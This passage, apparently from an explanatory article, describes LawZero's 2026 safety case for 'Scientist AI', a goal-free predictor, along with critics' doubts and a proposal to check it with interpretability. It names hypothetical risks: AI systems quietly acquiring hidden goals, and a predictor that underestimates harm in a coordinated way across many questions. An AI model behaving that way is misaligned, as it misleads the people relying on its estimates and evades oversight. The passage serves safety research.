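Some researchers hope to guarantee good behaviour by designing the training rather than by analysing the finished network. In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that builds on the ideas of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a mathematical safety case for "Scientist AI", a system that predicts honestly and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a response to the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes will quietly acquire goals. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. According to the safety case,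 such patterns are rare at the start of training, and training does not directly reward them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics can be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. The proof also relies on assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. Mechanistic interpretability might help test those assumptions, for instance by checking whether a trained predictor's estimates of harm share a hidden cause that could make them all too low at once.
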